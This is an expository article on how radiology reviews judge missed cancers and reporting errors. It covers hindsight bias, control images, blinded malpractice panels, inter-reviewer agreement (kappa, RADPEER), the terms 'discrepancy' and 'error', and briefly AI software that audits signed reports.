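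### The same mammograms, reviewed differently

In *Influence of review design on percentages of missed interval breast cancers* (2005), Hofvind, Skaane and Vitak tested how much the review method affects the number of cancers counted as missed. Radiologists reviewed the screening mammograms of the same 231 Norwegian women in several ways. When they read individually, 46 of the cancers (19.9%) counted as missed if they did not know which women had developed cancer, and 83 (35.9%) if they knew the diagnosis. Under the strictest scoring rule, three (1.3%) counted as missed.

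Knowing the diagnosis nearly doubled the count, while the choice of scoring rule could change it by a factor of 15 or more. Studies in this field focus mostly on hindsight, but a programme that wanted a flattering result could do more by changing its scoring rule. If applied to the 911 Norwegian interval cancers, the highest percentage would mean that radiologists had missed 10% of visible cancers, and the lowest would mean 0.4%.

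*Radiological review of interval cancers in Stockholm* (McCann, 1999) compared reviews of interval cancers with and without other mammograms mixed in. Radiologists read 59 mammograms taken before an interval cancer, shuffled among 416 others, nearly all from women without cancer. They had to mark where the tumour would later appear, without seeing the diagnostic images. Three groups of reviewers correctly picked out 15%, 15% and 12% of the cancers. When they reviewed only the interval cancers, the figures were 27%, 27% and 25%.

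Only four of the 59 cancers (7%) were picked out by every screening unit under both methods. A strict programme could count just those four as missed, while a less strict one could count all 20 (34%) that anyone found in the unmixed set.

The reviewers of the unmixed set knew that every woman had developed cancer. They apparently didn't know where, since one unit marked the wrong area or the wrong breast almost as often as the right place. If the study had counted any suspicious mark as a miss, regardless of location, that unit's miss rate would have been close to half of all the cancers. Some of the correct marks were presumably lucky guesses.

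Houssami and Hunter describe a third comparison, by Ciatto and colleagues (2007), in which six radiologists read the same 100 mammograms three times, two weeks apart, with more information each time. Twenty of the women were later diagnosed with an interval cancer.

| Mammograms | What the reviewers knew | Classed as missed |
|---|---|---|
| 231 interval cancers (Hofvind and colleagues) | Not which women had cancer | 19.9% |
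| | The diagnosis | 35.9% |
| 59 interval cancers (McCann) | Not which women had cancer | 12–15% |
| | That all the women had cancer | 25–27% |
| 20 interval cancers (Ciatto and colleagues) | Not which women had cancer | 24% |
| | That they were reviewing interval cancers | 33% |
| | The same, with the diagnostic mammograms | 42% |

With only 20 cancers, the rise from 24% to 42% means an increase from about five cancers to about eight. The readings also always came in the same order, so the radiologists may have found more partly because they were getting used to the images. But all three studies found a difference in the same direction.

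Ciatto's six radiologists agreed more closely when they had more information. Their individual results ranged from 10% to 40% without information, and from 35% to 50% with the diagnostic mammograms. But the extra information also took them further from the conditions in which the first radiologist worked. A hospital that judges reviews by how well the reviewers agree would therefore favor the review with the most hindsight.

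### What reviewers find on normal images

If reviewers call 40% of the images taken before a cancer diagnosis suspicious, we can't interpret that figure without knowing what percentage of control images, taken from people who did not develop the disease, they would also call suspicious. That percentage can be surprisingly high.

The To-Be 1 trial in Bergen compared ordinary mammography with tomosynthesis, which shows the breast as a stack of thin slices. Tomosynthesis should have revealed more cancers but did not. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues investigated whether the radiologists had overlooked them in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening* (2024). Five breast radiologists from outside the trial read 239 of the tomosynthesis examinations without knowing the outcomes. Of these, 19 came before an interval cancer and 91 before a cancer found at the next screening. Another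 90 were normal, and 39 were false alarms, where the trial had recalled a woman who turned out not to have cancer.

The readers used the five-point Norwegian screening scale, on which 2 means "probably benign". Moshina and colleagues counted an examination as a false negative in this blinded review if at least two of the five readers gave it a 2 or higher:

| Examination | Scored 2 or higher by at least two of five readers |
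|---|---|
| Before an interval cancer | 2 of 19 (10.5%) |
| Before a cancer found at the next screening | 39 of 91 (42.9%) |
| Normal | 43 of 90 (47.8%) |
| False alarm in the trial | 35 of 39 (89.7%) |

The readers were therefore no more suspicious of images that preceded a cancer than of normal ones. Without the control images, the 42.9% would have looked like a high miss rate.

Moshina and colleagues are inconsistent about whether a reader had to mark the cancer site for an examination to count as flagged. Their abstract requires a score at the site, while their methods mention only the score. The counts suggest that location was not considered. All five readers gave both breasts a 1 in 53 of the 110 examinations taken before a cancer was diagnosed, and the results table counts the other 57 as flagged by at least one reader. Ignoring location makes the comparison with normal images fair,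 because a normal image has no cancer site. But it means that some of the 39 supposed misses may be marks in the wrong place.

These readers flagged examinations far more often than radiologists do at work. In routine Norwegian screening, only about 10% of women get a score of 2 or higher from at least one of the two radiologists. A reviewer in a study has less reason to hold back, because a score of 2 doesn't lead to a discussion or a recall. Some of the five also worked in countries with different scoring systems, and nearly half the examinations came from women who developed cancer.

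The readers flagged the normal control images more than four times as often as images taken before an interval cancer, and chance is an unlikely explanation even with only 19 cases. The normal examinations may have been unusual in some way, in which case 47.8% is too high a baseline.

The result again depended heavily on the choice of rule. Of the 91 examinations that preceded a cancer found at the next screening, 57% received a score of 2 or higher from at least one reader, but only 15% received a score of 3 or higher from three or more readers. One reader flagged 45 of the 91 and another flagged 16.

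Afterwards the five reviewers met to discuss the 57 flagged examinations, using the diagnostic images and pathology results. They classed 17 of the 91 (18.7%) and one of the 19 interval cancers as false negatives, which they defined as obvious findings at the cancer site. The informed review produced fewer misses than the blinded one, the reverse of what Hofvind and Ciatto found. This was partly because "obvious" is a stricter test than a score of 2, and partly because knowing the location allowed the reviewers to discard marks unrelated to the tumour. They did not go back to the 53 examinations that all five had scored as normal, so they could not identify any tumour they had all missed.

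A review limited to interval cancers would have found only one of these 18 misses, because the other 17 were detected at the next screening.

In one calculation, Moshina and colleagues add all 41 examinations flagged in the blinded review to the 95 cancers the trial found with tomosynthesis, as if each were a cancer that a better reader would have caught. The control images don't support that assumption. In another calculation, they add the 18 from the informed review instead, which is easier to defend. Neither calculation shows a significant difference between tomosynthesis and ordinary mammography, so their main conclusion doesn't depend on the first.

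Control images can also support the claim that radiologists missed something. In a large American trial of CT screening for lung cancer, 44 of the 1,060 participants in the CT group who had lung cancer were diagnosed within a year of a negative scan. In *Lung Cancer Diagnosed Following a Negative CT Screening Examination*, Gierada (2012) proposed a review to determine whether radiologists had overlooked or misinterpreted these cancers or whether the cancers were new or undetectable.

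In *Interval lung cancer after a negative CT screening examination*, Gierada, Pinsky and colleagues matched the 44 scans with 44 negative scans of people who did not develop lung cancer. On review, 40 of the 44 cancer patients' scans (91%) met the trial's criteria for a positive result, as did 17 of the 44 control scans (39%). Pearson's trade press article, *Most interval lung cancers missed at NLST screening*, opens by describing the 40 cancers as "present but overlooked" and mentions the controls only later.

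How many of the 44 cancers were really visible? Suppose reviewers always flag a scan with a visible cancer, and flag the other patients' scans as often as they flag controls. Then

share visible = (share of patients flagged − share of controls flagged) / (1 − share of controls flagged)

which is the Rogan-Gladen correction with a sensitivity of 100%. For the lung trial it gives (0.91 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 85%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 61% to 94%. The headline is therefore an exaggeration but not a large one. For the 91 mammography examinations the same formula gives a negative number, and the confidence interval allows anything from no visible cancers to about one in six.

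The formula treats a flagged control as the kind of false alarm that a cancer patient's scan could also produce, which is only partly right in the lung trial. A nodule of 4 millimetres or more met the criteria whether or not it was cancer, so many of the 17 controls probably had real nodules that the first radiologist had also left out or dismissed. The reviewers separately rated how likely each abnormality was to be cancer, and those ratings were higher for the cancer patients' scans too.

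Reviewers in two other lung trials found much lower figures, but they used a different criterion. They judged whether the tumour was present on the earlier image, whereas the American CT reviewers judged whether the scan should have counted as positive. In the Dutch-Belgian CT trial, two radiologists who knew where each tumour was could see it on the earlier scan in 22 of 61 patients, or 36% (*Computed tomographic characteristics of interval and post screen carcinomas* (2015)). Some of those cancers appeared only after the screening had ended, so they had more time to develop from nothing. Kvale, Johnson and colleagues, in *Interval lung cancers not detected on screening chest X-rays*, judged that cancer was probably present on 45 of 127 negative X-rays (35%). Because the criteria differed, these figures don't show that American CT readers were more than twice as careless.

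### Experiments on seeing it all along

Hospital reviews rarely separate the effect of hindsight from the other things that change when someone looks again, so psychologists have studied it in the laboratory. In 2004, Harley, Carlsen and Loftus showed people blurred photographs of celebrities that slowly became clear, and recorded when they recognised each face. When later asked how blurred the picture had been at that moment, people consistently chose a blurrier picture than the one they had recognised. In a related experiment, children and adults who knew what a blurred object was overestimated how well their peers would recognise it.

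Hindsight bias seems to be very general. In *Hindsight Bias from 3 to 95 Years of Age*, Bernstein, Erdfelder and colleagues (2011) gave 194 people visual and verbal tasks and found the bias in every age group.

Chen, Littlefair and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Visual Hindsight Bias on Radiologist Perception*, tested hindsight bias with chest X-rays. Sixteen radiologists each looked at 15 images with a single lung nodule and could adjust the blur in 25 steps. They first reduced the blur until they found the nodule, then increased it until they could no longer see it. The two levels of blur would be about the same if knowing where the nodule was made no difference, but they differed (p = 0.02). The effect was larger for faint nodules, and experience did not reduce it.

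Chen and colleagues then explained hindsight bias to the radiologists, asked them to counteract it and repeated the experiment. This time they found no significant difference (p = 0.97) and concluded that radiologists can compensate for the bias once they know about it.

The experiment is weak evidence that a warning reduces hindsight bias, though a warning would be very easy to give. If the radiologists saw the same images the second time, they already knew where the nodules were when they began reducing the blur. Hindsight would then have affected both halves of the test, and the difference between them could have vanished without anyone becoming less biased. A radiologist who wants to compensate can also stop earlier when adding blur. A second group that repeated the task without the warning would have shown how much the warning contributed.

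Other research suggests that hindsight bias is hard to reduce. Harley and colleagues told participants about the bias and asked them to avoid it, but it did not shrink. A meta-analysis by Guilbault and colleagues, published the same year, found no significant benefit from attempts to reduce it.

Schill, Gray and Brady (2023), in *Visual hindsight bias for abnormal mammograms in radiologists*, raise another objection to the chest X-ray experiment. Because the radiologists changed the blur gradually, they may have held on to their earlier answer ("there is a nodule here") after they had stopped seeing anything, which would be a bias in decision rather than perception. To separate the two, Schill and colleagues showed experienced mammography readers mammograms for three seconds each, with varying amounts of visual noise. Half contained a mass and half calcifications (small calcium deposits),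 and after each image the radiologists rated how confident they were about which it contained.

The radiologists viewed the mammograms in sets of six, shuffled at each noise level so that repeating their previous answer would not help. In some sets they saw the clear versions first, and in others the noisiest. Their score was the area under the curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. On the noisiest images, they scored 0.60 if they had already seen the clear versions and 0.55 if they had not (p = 0.005). Seeing the clear versions first gave no overall benefit across all the noise levels. The abstract mentions 40 radiologists, but the methods section mentions 34, which matches the statistical tests.

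The effect is small, and memory may explain some of it. A radiologist who recognised the outline of a breast through the noise could have remembered that it contained a mass. Schill and colleagues grouped similar outlines together to make this harder. They did not test a warning. They also asked what kind of abnormality was present, not whether there was one, so we can't convert five points into a number of extra misses in an interval cancer review.

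Hindsight made the radiologists in this experiment more accurate. A reviewer who notices a faint tumour only after seeing it clearly on a later scan may be seeing something real, but she may wrongly assume that her colleague could have seen it as easily without that scan.

### Location, suspicion and blame

A reviewer who knows the outcome also knows where to look, is more ready to call something suspicious, and judges the first radiologist more harshly.

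The simplest advantage an informed reviewer has is knowing the tumour's location. The first radiologist had to search the whole image, while the reviewer can go straight to one spot. In Ciatto's study, showing reviewers the diagnostic mammograms, which reveal the tumour's position, raised the share of cancers they classed as missed from 33% to 42%. Whether this is a bias depends on what the review is meant to find out. Reviewers should know the location when judging whether a tumour left a mark on the image, since otherwise they will overlook some tumours and count marks elsewhere. They should not know it when judging whether a competent radiologist would have noticed the mark.

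Knowing that a woman developed cancer makes reviewers more suspicious even when they do not know where the tumour is. The Stockholm reviewers nearly doubled their count once they knew that every woman had developed cancer, though they still had to find the tumours themselves. With no healthy women in the set, they could mark a doubtful shadow without risking a needless recall. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect when radiologists read the same mammograms in a laboratory set with many cancers and in a clinic where cancers were rare. In Ciatto's study, telling radiologists only that they were reviewing interval cancers added nine points, and showing them the diagnostic images added another nine.

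Even when reviewers agree on what is visible, hindsight can make them judge it more harshly. Two reviewers may both see a faint density where the tumour later grew, but they still have to decide whether it was a minimal sign or a miss. The face experiments suggest that they will overrate how noticeable it was. In the Norwegian review, 28% of the interval cancers were classed as having minimal signs and 24% as missed. If reviewers had classed half of the minimal-sign cancers as missed instead, the missed share would have risen to 38% with no change in what they saw on the mammograms.

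None of these studies measured that last effect in a real review. A programme could measure it by having all its reviewers mark and describe the findings blind, telling half of them the diagnosis, and then asking all of them which findings a colleague should have acted on.

### Reducing the bias

Mixing in control images is the best-tested remedy, and it roughly halved the count in Stockholm. Reviewers still don't behave as they would at work, as the To-Be 1 readers showed. The controls are useful because they measure how far the reviewers' behaviour is from normal, so a review should always publish how often reviewers flagged the controls. The controls have to be ordinary normal images, because a programme that uses unusually difficult ones will conclude that its radiologists missed almost nothing.

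Reviewers can also read the old image before they see the new one. In a British review of 208 interval cancers that Houssami and Hunter describe, radiologists knew that all the women had developed cancer, but they read the screening mammograms without knowing where it was before looking at the diagnostic mammograms. They classed 26% of the cancers as false negatives. Of the screening mammograms with an abnormality, 37% had looked malignant, 39% had subtle changes and 21% had features that the radiologists saw only after looking at the diagnostic images. If these abnormal mammograms are the same cases as the 26%, only about one interval cancer in ten had looked malignant at screening.

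Reviewers can write down their opinion of the earlier image before opening the later one, which takes almost no extra effort. This stops them from using the cancer's location or revising their memory of what they saw, but they still know there is a cancer to find. Peer review software that pairs a new scan with an old one could work the same way by showing the old one first.

The most realistic method is to mix the old images into routine work so that the reader doesn't know it is a review. A pilot study that Houssami and Hunter cite used this method and found that reviewers who knew they were looking at interval cancers called more of them positive than readers who didn't know. This method has the same practical drawbacks as inserting known cancers for quality control. An AI system could also read the old image without being given the outcome, and *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation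 of Cognitive Bias* presents AI as a possible way to counter hindsight bias.

Using reviewers from outside the programme seems to matter less. In Stockholm, readers were no more lenient towards films from their own unit, although they knew that outsiders were reviewing the same films. In Trento, Italy, reviewers read the mammograms blind and mixed with normal ones. An outside panel classed 18.4% of 103 interval cancers as missed, and an internal panel classed 17.4% as missed. There is little sign in either programme that reviewers were reluctant to criticise colleagues, though such reluctance may distort everyday peer review.

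### Blinded panels in malpractice cases

Hindsight can be most damaging in court. Schill and colleagues describe a case in which a radiologist reported an elderly man's chest X-ray as normal. The man later fell ill, another scan showed a large mass, and he died. When his family sued, a second radiologist examined the original X-ray and could see the mass. Schill and colleagues say this sequence is common.

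The second radiologist was probably right about the mass, but the court needs to know whether a reasonably competent radiologist would have reported it. That is hard to judge for someone who has read the lawsuit. It is even harder for jurors, because a lawyer will point to the mass before they have had a chance to look for it themselves.

A blinded panel would give the court better evidence. Someone independent would mix the X-ray with others of the same type, most of them normal, and ask several radiologists to report them all without mentioning the lawsuit. The court would then hear how many radiologists reported the mass, and how often they described a mass on the normal X-rays.

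The panel would have to be fairly large. If four out of ten radiologists report the mass, the true share among all radiologists could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. Ten are enough only when they nearly all agree. If nine report it, at least 55% of radiologists probably would, and if only one does, probably fewer than 45% would.

Blinded radiologists may still do better than they would on an ordinary working day, as those in the experiment by Evans and colleagues did. So if most of a panel misses the mass, that is strong evidence in the radiologist's favour, but if most of the panel finds it, that is weaker evidence against them. Even if 70% of competent radiologists would find a tumour in the clinic, 30% would miss it, so one such miss is weak evidence of incompetence. Courts would still have to decide how large a majority makes a miss negligent, but they could argue about a number instead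 of one expert's impression.

### The case for informed review

Radiologists who defend informed review can point out that it is often the best way to show that nobody made a mistake. If reviewers know where a tumour was and still can't see it on the earlier mammogram, it was almost certainly not visible. Hovda's group could find nothing on the earlier mammograms in 48% of the Norwegian interval cancers, and hindsight would, if anything, have lowered that figure. *Breast cancer missed at screening; hindsight or mistakes?* (Hovda, Larsen and Romundstad, 2023) also reports no visible signs on most of the earlier mammograms. An informed review therefore gives a good upper limit on the number of misses, even if it is a poor estimate of how many a competent radiologist would have avoided.

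There is also evidence that the cancers classed as missed really were different. In a Dutch review of 800 interval cancers, radiologists classed 31% of those found within a year of screening as missed, compared with 19% of those found in the second year. A cancer that causes symptoms within months is more likely to have been present at screening, so we would expect this difference if the reviewers were seeing real tumours. The reviewers may have been influenced by knowing the dates, but we would not expect hindsight bias alone to make their classifications vary with time since screening. The evidence from tumour size is less clear. In an earlier Norwegian review, missed cancers averaged 23 millimetres at diagnosis and true interval cancers 18, but Hovda's larger study found no differences in the tissue characteristics it compared.

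Informed review is also good for teaching, which doesn't require an accurate miss rate. In the British study, the features that radiologists most often misinterpreted were granular calcifications (38%), asymmetric densities (27%) and distorted tissue (22%). A department can use these findings to decide what to practise. In the American lung trial, 16 of the abnormalities that reviewers found were lung nodules, but 20 were masses in the centre of the chest or lesions in the airways. A radiologist who looks mainly for nodules on a screening CT could learn a lot from that.

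*Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 43-year-old woman whose mammogram in 2015 showed calcifications that the radiologist considered benign. In 2020, a different radiologist noticed that their number had slowly increased and that they looked suspicious, and a biopsy found an early cancer confined to the milk ducts. The article uses the case to warn against relying too heavily on an earlier opinion. A discrepancy rate would not have identified that reliance as the cause, though the images alone can't show whether the 2015 opinion was unreasonable at the time.

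Teaching from missed cancers can mislead trainees, because every example turned out to be cancer. A trainee who studies 50 faint asymmetries that became tumours may start recalling every woman with a faint asymmetry, yet the To-Be 1 readers found something to flag on almost half of the normal examinations. A department can guard against this by adding similar-looking images from healthy women and revealing the outcomes only after the trainees have decided whom to recall.

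## Disagreement over what counts as an error

Blinding and control images limit how much hindsight can influence reviewers, but radiologists with the same images and information still often disagree about whether a report was wrong. One reason is that "was this an error?" combines several questions.

### Four questions behind one score

Suppose a chest CT shows a 3 mm white dot in the right lung that the report doesn't mention. The reviewer first has to decide whether the dot is a nodule or a blood vessel seen end-on, and specialists can disagree. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)* examined how much the "truth" in nodule studies depends on who supplies it. Four chest radiologists marked nodules on the same 30 CT scans, first alone and then while able to see one another's marks.

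Radiologists disagree about whether a report should mention very small nodules, most of which are harmless. Some list every one, while others leave them out to spare the patient needless follow-up scans.

Leaving a dot out of a scan report almost certainly doesn't matter for a healthy 30-year-old, but in someone with bowel cancer the same dot could be the first sign that the cancer has spread.

The reviewer must also judge whether a competent colleague would have missed the finding. A 3 mm nodule is easy to overlook among blood vessels of the same width, but it stands out much more near the edge of the lung, where the vessels are too thin to see.

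Under the ACR's definitions, the number in a RADPEER score rates how excusable the miss was, and the letter shows whether it was likely to matter. The score doesn't separately record whether a finding was present and whether it belonged in the report. A reviewer who takes a spot on the image for a vessel and one who sees a nodule but thinks it too small to report would both give a 1. Two reviewers who give a 2a and a 3a may agree about everything on the image and differ only about how alert a competent radiologist should be.

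British guidance distinguishes more clearly between discrepancy, error and harm. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Professional duty of candour* (2022) covers when doctors must tell patients that something went wrong. It defines a discrepancy as a difference between the original report and a later reinterpretation, which may draw on new information. The discrepancy is an error only if reviewers decide that the original report was less complete than one could reasonably expect from the information available at the time. Whether the error caused harm is a separate question, which the College advises radiologists not to answer without the doctors who treat the patient.

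In one of the College's worked cases, an 80-year-old man has a 5 cm lung tumour, and a CT from five years earlier shows a 7 mm nodule in the same place. All the reviewers see the nodule and agree that the report should have mentioned it, so the omission counts as an error. But a lung specialist concludes that the man was already too ill for radical treatment at the time of the earlier scan, so the error did no harm, and the hospital's policy doesn't require it to notify him.

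In the other case, a man has kidney cancer, and a CT from 20 months earlier shows a slight irregularity in the kidney's outline. The reviewers decide that the original report was reasonable and nobody made an error. If the irregularity was the tumour, this was a miss in the ordinary sense, because the report left out an abnormality that was visible on the image.

Courts apply a different standard. Brady quotes a Wisconsin appeals court, which held that negligence depends on whether the radiologist used the skill and care of a reasonable doctor, not on whether a reasonable doctor should have detected the abnormality. Under that standard, a radiologist who searched the film properly could miss something that most colleagues would have found and still not be negligent.

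### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose two reviewers go through the same 100 discrepancies and decide whether each is significant:

| | Second reviewer: significant | Second reviewer: not significant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: significant | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| First reviewer: not significant | 15 | 50 | 65 |

They agree on 70 of the 100, but some of that agreement could be luck. Each reviewer calls 35% of the cases significant. If they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have said "significant" in 0.35 × 0.35, or about 12%, of cases and "not significant" in 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%. Chance alone would therefore produce 54.5% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the reviewers covered:

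kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545), or 0.34.

The number of significant errors attributed to the department depends on how the reviewers' judgments are counted. The total is 20 if both reviewers must agree and 50 if one is enough. If the department had employed only one of them, it would have counted 35. Kappa shows that the reviewers disagree a lot, but it can't show which count is closest to the truth.

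The formula also explains why kappa falls when nearly all the cases belong in one category. Suppose the reviewers again split on 30 cases, 15 each way, but both say "significant" in only five cases and "not significant" in 65. They still agree on 70%, but each says "not significant" 80% of the time, which raises chance agreement to 68% and lowers kappa to 0.06. If one answer is nearly always right, two people who gave it without looking would also agree nearly always, so careful reviewers can do only slightly better than chance. A few disagreements over the rare cases are then enough to lower kappa substantially.

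Viera (2005) gives a real example from doctors who examined patients' chests. They agreed on wheezing in 79% of cases, with a kappa of 0.51. They agreed on tactile fremitus, a vibration felt through the chest wall when the patient speaks, in 85% of cases, but kappa was only 0.01. These figures imply that chance agreement was about 57% for wheezing and 85% for tactile fremitus. Chance agreement would reach 85% if, for example, each doctor reported the vibration in 8% of patients.

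A low kappa is therefore not proof of careless reviewing, and a study should publish the full table of verdicts beside it.

### Twenty-one radiologists score 25 discrepancies

In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012), Leila Bender of the University of Washington and her colleagues tested how well radiologists agree on RADPEER scores. They gave 21 specialist radiologists 25 known discrepancies from their quality database. Each radiologist received the anonymous images, the reason for the examination and a description of the discrepancy, but not the original report or its author's name. The radiologists scored each case on the four-point scale in use at the time.

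Scoring these cases should have been easier than ordinary peer review. The radiologists didn't have to find anything, because the description told them what was in dispute, and they couldn't protect a friend or punish a rival. Even so, agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.11 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.16). When Bender's group merged the scores into two categories, 1–2 and 3–4, kappa rose to 0.20 (0.13 to 0.27). They chose this split because departments often send cases with the higher scores for further review. They also analyzed subgroups to see how specialists judged the cases, and found no significant differences in agreement.

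A kappa of 0.20 could mean different rates of disagreement, depending on how the scores were distributed. If half of the scores were in the group needing further review and half were not, two radiologists would agree on 60% of cases, only slightly more than the 50% expected by chance. If nine in ten scores were in one of the two groups, they would agree on 86%.

In 20 of the 25 cases, the radiologists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy. That count makes the disagreement look greater than it was, because 21 people scored each case and a single dissenter was enough to put it in dispute. If each radiologist had given a score of 1 to a random 7% of the cases, we would expect about 20 of the 25 to have at least one dissenter.

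A British study of discrepancy scoring found a mean kappa of 0.17, about the same as Bender's. The researchers suggested that either the scale was at fault or the scorers needed more training. Experts in other fields have similar difficulty scoring each other's work. Pier (2017) describes agreement between reviewers of scientific grant applications as typically poor.

According to Health Imaging, Bender and her colleagues concluded that the RADPEER scoring system "has little worth" and questioned its use for comparing doctors and hospitals. That seems fair for a score that one reviewer gives to one case. Random disagreement tends to average out over thousands of reviews, but differences in strictness don't if the same few people do all the scoring. *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program* cites earlier figures from a single institution, where the share of reports that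 received a 2 ranged from 0% to 7.3% between radiologists. Chance and different workloads may explain part of that range. If the rest reflects personal habit, a radiologist could look worse than a colleague just because a stricter person reviewed her.

### "Discrepancy" or "error"?

Many radiologists avoid the word "error" because their judgements differ so much. Brady argues that the word implies one reading was indisputably correct and the radiologist should have reached it. In his view, many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion between conscientious doctors, and "discrepancy" describes them better. He doesn't deny that real errors are frequent. In *Error in radiology*, Maskell (2018) also treats error as inherent in the work and wants radiologists and patients to share an understanding of what imaging can't do.

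The Royal College of Radiologists says that nobody can recreate the conditions of the first reading. A hospital can give a later reader the same images and notes, but it can't reproduce the first reader's interruptions or state of mind. The College also argues that two readings can be equally valid at the time, even if one later turns out to be wrong.

These are good reasons for caution, but the definitions that go with them have odd consequences. Brady, Ó Laoide and colleagues (2012), in *Discrepancy and Error in Radiology*, state that errors can arise only where the correct interpretation is not in dispute. Taken literally, this would mean that at most five of Bender's 25 cases could be errors. Adding reviewers could only lower that number, since each might dissent, even though it wouldn't change the quality of the original readings.

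In his later article, Brady defines an error more workably as a reading that deviates substantially from the consensus of one's peers. Under this definition the consensus can never be wrong, so nobody has made an error if every reviewer overlooks a tumour, but a radiologist who correctly reports a cancer too faint for the others to see has made one. A biopsy could settle such cases, but Brady notes that pathology is not commonly used to decide whether someone made an error.

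A milder word than "error" can also hide real failures. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates British doctors, describes a man who has a neck X-ray after a fall and whose report says there is no fracture. Six months later he is coughing up blood, and a second radiologist finds a large, now inoperable lung tumour that is clearly visible at the edge of the old X-ray. The GMC's *Radiologist error* calls the missed tumour an error and says the man must be told about it.

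In the same case, the second radiologist avoids writing that her colleague "should" have seen the mass or that missing it was "understandable". RADPEER reviewers have to choose between those two judgments when they score a miss as 2 or 3. The GMC's approach is better for a patient's record because the second radiologist can state what is on the film without first deciding how much to blame her colleague.

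The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman's *Unlocking Solutions in Imaging* describes patients who lost the chance of an earlier diagnosis or of treatment that might have prolonged their lives, and one avoidable death. In half of the cases, hospitals had not followed national guidelines on reporting unexpected findings, which is a failure of procedure rather than a disagreement over what an image shows. The ombudsman investigates complaints, so these cases don't show how common such failures are.

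The College's rule could also hide failures because assessments take time. British hospitals perform around 100,000 imaging studies a day, and the College puts discrepancies at 3% to 30% of reports. Even 3% would mean 3,000 discrepancies a day, far too many for a panel to assess them all. Under the College's definition, a discrepancy that nobody assesses does not count as an error, however obvious it is. A hospital could therefore report few errors because its radiologists are good or because it held few assessments.

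Patients who ask about an earlier scan are entitled to hear the result of any assessment, whatever it is. If patients don't know to ask, the hospital is legally required to tell them only if it decides that an error caused harm. This gives hospitals a reason to call a missed finding a "discrepancy" rather than an error, so it matters that the College wants the assessment to be independent.

"Discrepancy" is the right word for a difference between readings that nobody has yet examined, but it is misleading as the final judgement on a missed tumour that every reviewer can plainly see. A department could use both "discrepancy" and "error" honestly if it published how many discrepancies it found, how many it assessed and how many of those it judged to be errors.

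### Written criteria and training

Written criteria work best when they cover facts rather than blame. Guérin and colleagues used a standard form to extract four items from each pair of head CT reports: the answer to the doctor's question, the major findings, the incidental findings and any recommendations for further tests. Nobody had to decide whether a colleague had been careless, but the form also recorded many differences that hardly mattered to the patient.

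Radiologists probably also agree more when the task is narrow. In *Subspecialty Second-Opinion in Multiple Myeloma CT*, two radiologists scored the discrepancies between original reports and specialist second opinions on 70 CT scans of patients with myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. Their kappa was 0.67, far above Bender's 0.11. But the mix of cases also differed. In the myeloma study, 46 of the 70 cases had no discrepancy, which gave the scorers plenty of straightforward cases to agree on, whereas Bender's radiologists saw only cases that someone had already flagged. We can't tell how much of the difference in agreement came from clearer criteria.

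A rule can make reviewers agree without making their verdict right. If a department decides that reports need to mention only nodules of 4 mm or more, its reviewers will quickly agree that leaving out a 3 mm nodule was not an error. Their agreement is not evidence that 4 mm is a sensible limit, which depends on what happens to patients with smaller nodules.

Training can raise agreement between reviewers without making their scores more accurate. Showing reviewers how their scores compare with their colleagues' might narrow the gap between strict and lenient reviewers. But if a course teaches everyone to excuse findings missed behind the heart, agreement (kappa) will rise and those misses will no longer be counted as errors. A proper test of training would include some cases with a known diagnosis and a second group of reviewers who score the same cases without the training.

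### Patient outcomes

A biopsy or a later scan can show whether something was there. It can't show whether the first radiologist should have reported it.

Outcomes are also an unreliable measure of how serious a mistake was. In the College's lung case, the missed nodule counted as harmless because the patient was too ill for treatment. The same mistake in a fitter patient might have been fatal. A department's rate of harmful errors therefore partly reflects how ill its patients are. *Auditing radiology reports* describes clinical impact as the most common way to classify discrepancies, and the one Britain's National Health Service advises. But it warns that these ratings are inconsistent and that impact is hard to judge from the scan and request form alone.

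Sympathy for the patient can also distort the other judgements. Brady cites research that found the outcomes of malpractice suits often depended on how badly the patient was injured rather than on what the doctor did.

### What a panel vote conceals

Panels are the usual answer to disagreement between individual reviewers. When a hospital has persistent doubts about a radiologist, Brady and colleagues recommend an external review of a random sample of cases by at least three radiologists with the same type of practice. They also suggest reviewing cases from other members of the department, with their consent. This is a useful safeguard because the comparison will show whether the panel is strict with everyone.

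Three reviewers are not many, however, if individual agreement is as poor as in Bender's study. If kappa approximates the reliability of a single reviewer's score, then the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate panels of k reviewers is

k × kappa / (1 + (k − 1) × kappa)

With a kappa of 0.20, this gives about 0.43 for panels of three. Reaching 0.8 would take 16 reviewers on each panel.

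A majority verdict also doesn't show how close the vote was. Suppose 60% of competent radiologists would call a particular report wrong. A panel of three, chosen at random and voting independently, would call it an error 65% of the time, and two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 46% of the time. If 90% of radiologists would call the report wrong, two panels would disagree only 5% of the time. Yet the hospital may record only "error" in both cases. Recording the votes would at least show which verdicts were unanimous.

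Even the votes may be misleading if the panel discusses the case first, because a junior member may defer to a senior one and three votes may then reflect one person's opinion. Members should write down their verdicts before the discussion, and the hospital should keep them. In RADPEER, a committee can change a reviewer's score before it goes to the ACR, so the national figures may not show the disagreement. A hospital could also test how repeatable its panel's verdicts are by giving the same discrepancies to two panels that have no contact with each other. Pier used a similar design, in which four panels reviewed applications from the same pool of grant applications.

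A vote also doesn't show why the members disagreed. If a panel decides by two to one that leaving out the 3 mm nodule was an error, the dissenter may think the dot is a blood vessel, that nodules this small don't belong in a report, or that anyone could have missed it. A later scan might settle the first objection, and a written rule might settle the second. A blinded panel like the one suggested for malpractice cases would give better evidence on the third, because members who know where the dot is can only imagine overlooking it.

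## AI as the second reader of radiologists' reports

Having radiologists read every image twice would take about twice as many of them. Software can do the second read more cheaply, and companies now sell systems that audit reports after radiologists have signed them. One program looks for abnormalities on the image, and a language tool lists the abnormalities that the radiologist mentioned in the report. A radiologist checks the case if the image program has found something that isn't on the list, but not if the two match.

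An audit like this finds omissions, but it can't detect the error when a radiologist describes a tumour and mistakes it for a scar, because the tumour is on both lists.

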